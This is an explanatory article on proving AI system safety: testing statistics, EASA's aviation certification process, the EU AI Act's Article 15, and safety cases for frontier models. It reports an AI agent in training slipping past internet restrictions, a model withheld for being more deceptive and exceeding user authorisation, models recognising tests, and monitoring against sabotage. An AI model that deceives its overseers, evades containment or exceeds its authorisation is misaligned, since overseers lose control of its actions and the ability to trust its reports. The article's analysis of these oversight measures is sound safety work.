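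Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs and a developer runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean result, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

So 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below 0.1%. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

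That may be enough for a spam filter, but for airliners, regulators want a catastrophic failure of a system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, and any change to the system would restart the count. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993.

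Chatbots have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a model fails on one request in 100,000, 3,000 tests have a 97% chance of missing the fault, but a service that handles a million requests a day will fail about ten times daily. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, worries about faults of this kind, such as a small chance that a model turns against people.

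The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. With the linear classifier described earlier, billions of tests with random noise would find no failure on the example picture, but the attacker needed only one chosen change to cause one.

### Dividing a claim into parts

Engineers can support very low failure rates by combining several systems. Suppose a small aircraft has a camera and a neural network that warn the pilot of other aircraft. Another aircraft comes onto a collision course once in 1,000 flight hours, and the camera system misses one in 1,000 of them. A separate radio system also misses one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the rate at which both miss is

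1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a billion per hour

Each system now needs about 3,000 clean test encounters, which is feasible. But the calculation holds only if the systems fail independently. Fog can blind the camera without affecting the radio, but it would blind two cameras at once. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program written separately by different people, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Attackers make this worse, because an input that fools one neural network often fools another.

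Aviation authorities usually ask software developers to trace every requirement to the code that meets it, then test each level of the design against its requirements, rather than measure a failure rate. Engineers draw this process as a V, which goes down from the whole aircraft to the code and back up through the tests. The method does not carry over directly to a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from its data and training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

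### The W-shaped process

In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, which develops a camera system of this kind, adapted the V to machine learning. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* explains that the resulting W adds controls on the data and the learning process, and steps to verify them. The table applies the steps named in EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) to the example camera, with a separate row for the operating conditions.

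| Step | Evidence the developer must produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A link from each requirement for the network to one for the aircraft, and a way to test it | Detect 99.9% of aircraft on a collision course at least 30 seconds before impact |
| Operating conditions | The permitted range of each condition, and a way to notice when the system leaves it | Daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, a clean lens |
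| Data management | Data that cover those conditions, checks on the labels, and test flights kept out of training | A minimum number of encounters for each kind of weather and terrain |
| Training | A record that would let another team repeat it | The network design, loss function, settings and random seeds |
| Check on the learning process | Results on unseen data, and little variation between repeated runs | Ten networks with different seeds that all meet the requirement |
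| Implementation | An account of every change made to fit the network onto the aircraft | Less precise numbers, to suit a smaller processor |
| Check on the deployed model | Results on the aircraft's own hardware | The test encounters, replayed through the real camera and processor |

The process also includes an independent review of the data and the learning.

Specifying the operating conditions makes the claim testable, but covering them takes a lot of data. Suppose the engineers divide each of five conditions, such as light and visibility, into four ranges. That gives 1,024 combinations, so 3,000 test encounters provide about three for each. If the system passes all three, the engineers can claim only that its failure rate in that combination is below 63%. To show a rate below 0.1% in every combination, they would need about three million encounters. In practice they have to argue that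 some combinations are alike, or limit the conditions in which the system may operate.

A repeated-training check would have exposed the problem D'Amour and colleagues found, where networks with the same test score behaved differently on altered pictures. It would probably miss a flaw that every run learns from the same data, such as relying on the surgical ink, so the data checks have to find that flaw. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that few verification methods examine how developers process their data, although a system is only as strong as its weakest component.

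The last two steps are necessary because the developer trains the network on one kind of computer and runs it on another. According to the joint report, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), the onboard system is close to ordinary avionics, apart from the specialised hardware that neural networks may need. Training is less familiar because everything from the data to the hardware can affect the result.

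### EASA's rules in 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, including systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. Public comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet responded to them in September. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would complete the work. The second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

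In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and on systems that may operate with no person present. Six years after the W-shaped process appeared, aviation still had no final general rules based on it. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* says that more research is needed into efficient and practicable ways of complying.

Approvals of individual products can come sooner. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites the agency's AI programme manager as saying that EASA might certify an AI traffic detector early in 2026 and keep assessing the detector's safety in service. No such certification seems to have been publicly announced.

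### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. More specifically, a provider must:

- State the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.
- Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, in itself or its surroundings. Backup systems are one way to do this.
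- Limit the risk that a system which keeps learning after release will learn from its own biased outputs.
- Take measures, where appropriate, against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

The article covers both accidental shift and deliberate attack, but it doesn't specify a radius or attack to test against, or a minimum score. Providers therefore have to decide what level is appropriate and justify their choice, with the help of technical standards.

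These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval of changes to the Act in June. The National Law Review reported in July that the changes had taken effect and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the second to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot falls under Article 15 only if it serves as a high-risk system.

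### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to justify such a decision. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a report that lays out the reasons and evidence for considering a system safe enough in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. A small part of one for the example camera might read:

- **Claim:** Within its operating conditions, the camera system misses at most one in 1,000 aircraft on a collision course.
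- **Argument:** The test encounters were independent and resembled those in service, so the 3/n rule applies.
- **Evidence:** The system missed none of 3,000 recorded encounters, and their weather and terrain match the records of ordinary flights.

Writing this down lets a reviewer challenge it. If the 3,000 encounters came from only 30 flights, with 100 very similar approaches on each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests. That would support only a miss rate below about 10%, which is too weak for the claim even if every test result was correct. The full case would need further claims, for example that the system detects fog and that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one in the tests.

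AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, helps engineers write this kind of argument for a machine-learning component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. The work is much like EASA's, but each stage also comes with a template for the matching part of the argument. AMLAS separates performance requirements from robustness requirements. It also requires the result to be checked by a separate team or on a separate data set, so that developers cannot tune the model to the final test.

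An argument that a system resists attacks has to state a threat model. A formal proof can be evidence that no change to the input within a given radius will make an attack succeed. Where no proof is possible, the developer can report how much skilled effort failed to break the system, but this supports a claim only about attackers with similar skill, time and access.

### Arguments about frontier models

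Researchers have published several outlines of safety cases for the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned a series of them for systems more advanced than those of the time, focusing on loss of control. One template, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, is for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm in cyberattacks. It starts with ways an attacker might use the model, turns each into test tasks, and uses the model's failure on them as evidence.

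The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities fails once tests show that it has them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that, by August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. A safety case for such a model has to show that safeguards would contain it or that it would not misuse its abilities. Both are harder to show than a lack of ability, since a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

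Full examples from developers are rare. Anthropic came close in 2025, when it argued in a report that the risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging the company's work was very low but not negligible. The outside evaluator METR reviewed the argument.

### OpenAI's September 2026 proposal

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

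The technical argument has three parts:

- **Alignment:** Developers remove flawed tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests. Automated graders do not see the model's reasoning, so training does not teach it to hide its intentions.
- **Containment:** Developers use versions of the model in training to attack its own test environment, then fix the gaps. They keep records of its actions that nobody can alter.
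- **Monitoring:** A live system looks for misaligned actions. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, also describes who reviews the argument under the proposal. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can then each stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that invalidates the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause all affected training.

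By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement them. The assignment of one assessor, Apollo Research, shows what such a case has to establish. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
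- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims have the same limit as any other clean test record, because rare behaviour may not have appeared yet. The fourth claim therefore matters more, since a reliable monitor could catch behaviour that the tests missed.

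### Models without fixed operating conditions

Critics can object that this kind of engineering depends on knowing where a system will operate. A camera is exposed to a limited range of weather, but people ask a chatbot about almost anything. OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

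A developer can limit the product instead of the model. An engineer can write down the operating conditions for an agent that only sorts invoices, even if its model could do much more. OpenAI's proposal similarly limits its case to a training run in a closed environment. The company now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access.

The argument then depends on how well that environment is isolated. OpenAI had already learned from the July attack on Hugging Face that it could not rely on isolation alone. Yet in September, an agent in training got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A safety case that listed "no internet access" among its operating conditions would have been wrong from that moment. The incident supports the demand for monitoring and a plan to pause, but it also shows how hard it is to enforce operating conditions on a system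 that can look for ways around them.

### Arguments written to persuade

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* also reports the objection that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. This has happened in aviation. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft and killed its 14 crew. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

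*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument its developer can defend, which implies that someone attacks it. OpenAI's written dissent is meant to provide that challenge, but its author and the leaders who review it all work for a company that wants to release models. Outside assessors are a better safeguard. Apollo, one such assessor, plans to publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

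In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi also doubts that completing OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of known dangers can leave out unknown ones, and a safety case needs an argument that the list is complete enough. Clymer defends safety cases on more modest grounds. He expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among the researchers who write them, which would be useful even if the final argument had gaps.

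### Cost and delay

OpenAI says its new requirements slow the release of models. Help Net Security reports that the expanded monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. If those models accounted for half of a project's computation, the whole project would need about 10% more. Stricter isolation took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

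These figures cover monitoring and containment, which a careful developer might want anyway. Nobody seems to have published the cost of preparing and reviewing the safety case itself. Each update to the model adds to that cost.

Validation is also meant to delay a release when tests find problems. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. The company still hopes to use the same base model for further training.

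A developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. In late 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores, but outsiders cannot check them because OpenAI calculated them on internal code.
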